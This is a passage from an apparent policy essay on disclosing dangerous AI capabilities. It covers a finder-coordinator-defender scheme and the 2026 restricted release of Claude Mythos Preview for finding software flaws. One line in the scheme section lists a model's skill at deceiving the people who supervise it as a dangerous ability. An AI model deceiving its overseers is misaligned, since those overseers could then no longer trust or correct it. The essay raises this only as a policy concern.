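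The process starts with a *finder*, who notices a model's dangerous ability and reports the evidence. The finder may be the developer, a tester it has hired, a government institute or an independent researcher. Finders have reasons to hesitate. A company may fear leaks, and a researcher might have to commit a crime to confirm a result, for instance by making a controlled substance to show that a model's recipe works.

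Each report goes to a *coordinator*, preferably a government office, which judges how serious it is and passes on the important ones. O'Brien and colleagues want the coordinator to have technical expertise, independence, the trust of both sides and extremely good security. They recommend a shared vocabulary for reports, modelled on a scheme that sorts software flaws by how urgently they need action.

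*Defenders* receive the report and prepare. A lead agency for each kind of danger would bring together the others who can help. Cloud companies could refuse to host a model. Firms that synthesise DNA could develop screening that does more than compare an order with known pathogens. For some abilities, such as a model's skill at deceiving the people who supervise it, no government agency would be the obvious lead.

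The order of these steps is meant to give defenders a head start, which lasts only while attackers don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. If Corvid's developer published the model's weights, anyone who heard about the ability could use it, and the head start would end.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an invented case. A developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator tells CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cyber defence. CISA confirms the finding and alerts the National Security Council. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws for patching. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. The scheme's design draws on interviews with 66 experts, but the good outcome in this case is an assumption.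 A real case tested parts of the scheme in 2026.

### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would not release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that would get access for defensive work, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

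The announcement described three flaws that maintainers had already patched, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which does not help attackers. Anthropic can later reveal the details, and anyone can then confirm that they match the hash.

Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners used the time to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Every Firefox user who installed the new version benefited, including people who had never heard of Mythos.

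CISA, which confirmed the danger and led the response in the 2024 scenario, did not have access to the model in April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic had briefed the agency on the model's abilities, but that CISA could not use it, while the National Security Agency could. In early June, CISA was reportedly about to get access, but federal technology officials were by then complaining privately that the White House's cyber office had not explained how to use the model, according to Defense One (2026).

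Hospitals mostly had to wait as well. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that power, water and healthcare were poorly represented in the initial group. It announced on 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, that about 150 more organisations would join once they met Anthropic's security requirements. Choosing big software makers first was sensible, since one fix at Microsoft protects millions of customers, but it does less for a hospital whose scanner runs software that no partner maintains.

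A hospital in California could at least read a warning. On 28 April, the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center published a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), advising public bodies to secure remote access at once and to shorten their patching times within 30 to 90 days. The hospital's team would have recognised that the advice applied to its login server. The centre also takes incident reports under SB 53, but the bulletin lists only public sources and dates the model's release a week late. So the office best placed to pass on a private warning seems to have relied on much the same information as was available to the public.

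### What the published results show

By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 possible flaws in open-source software as serious. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

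In November, a harsher assessment by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. The ratio of these numbers, 0.6 percent, is not a valid repair rate. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the findings include every possible flaw that its models suggested, before anyone had checked it. The count of fixes is probably too low. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice that count, and the 271 fixes in Firefox alone exceed it.

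VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of those 442 flaws, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The low number could equally be a sign of success, because flaws patched before attackers learn of them should rarely turn up in attacks.

Human review is the slow part of handling the software flaws that AI models find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in six months the company's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and people had reviewed about 6,000. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, even if the models found nothing more. Anthropic therefore began sending unreviewed reports to projects that asked for them.

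Evidence on those reports is mixed. Outside testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version of the service and rejected only one as invalid, though 11 were duplicates, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). But VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The results may differ because a tester can confirm that a bug exists, but a maintainer knows whether anyone could exploit it in practice.

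### What a duty would have added

Anthropic warned defenders voluntarily and chose which ones to warn. A law modelled on the 2024 proposal would have required it to tell a coordinator as soon as it discovered the ability, and would have given CISA a claim to the information that did not depend on negotiations. This would have mattered because relations between the company and the government were bad. In mid-April, the White House was discussing access to the model while other officials were trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

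A duty could also have set rules for choosing recipients, so that healthcare and water were included from the start. It could have set dates for reporting results too. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and produced its first in 45, but *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recounts that the ledger behind it was then not updated from 22 May until early September. Common definitions of "finding" and "fixed" would have prevented much of the argument over the totals.

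Under a voluntary system, defenders get time to prepare only when a company chooses to warn them. Mandatory disclosure would therefore help most with the next developer, which may be less willing to do so. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without adequate safeguards.

Disclosure alone would not have fixed Firefox, however. Mozilla needed to run the model, and an ordinary reporting duty doesn't require a company to give others access to its model or pay for their use of it. A legislature could require companies to give selected defenders access, but it would have to decide who pays and who is liable if a defender leaks the model.

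### Responses that do harm or come to nothing

Declaring an ability may encourage rivals to match it. Anthropic argued in its announcement that such abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber attack less than five months later, but this doesn't show that the announcement sped up OpenAI's work, because companies plan large training runs long in advance and were already competing on programming, which uses many of the same skills. A disclosure is more likely to start a race if it reveals an ability that rivals had thought impossible, or a method for producing it.

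Attackers may also learn from disclosure which models are worth stealing. Two weeks after the announcement, the press reported that three people had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through a contractor's systems. Anthropic said it had revoked their access and knew of no other problem. Nobody has shown that the publicity drew them, but each organisation that receives a restricted model gives attackers another place to steal it from. SB 53 probably would not have required a report of the incident, since the three accessed the model but not its weights, and no injury followed.

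Other recipients will want to act but won't be able to. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce by April 2026, according to Axios, and its acting director told Congress that the agency's resources were more limited than he would like. Even with access from the first day, it might have struggled to advise every power company and hospital that asked.

The hospital's own problem is finding the staff time to install patches. Suppose its team normally handles 20 patches a month and spends two hours testing and installing each one, for a total of 40 hours. One partner, Palo Alto Networks, released more than five times its usual number of patches in May. If patches from all the hospital's suppliers increased fivefold, the team would need 200 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job. The team also has to work quickly, because the software industry's convention is to publish the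 details of a flaw around 45 days after its patch appears, and skilled attackers can often work out the flaw from the patch sooner.

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this in 2023, writing that automated discovery of flaws could favour defenders if they patch the flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Large software companies may meet that condition. A small hospital can't meet it by reading more disclosures, and may gain more from a supplier that installs patches for it or a grant for another technician.
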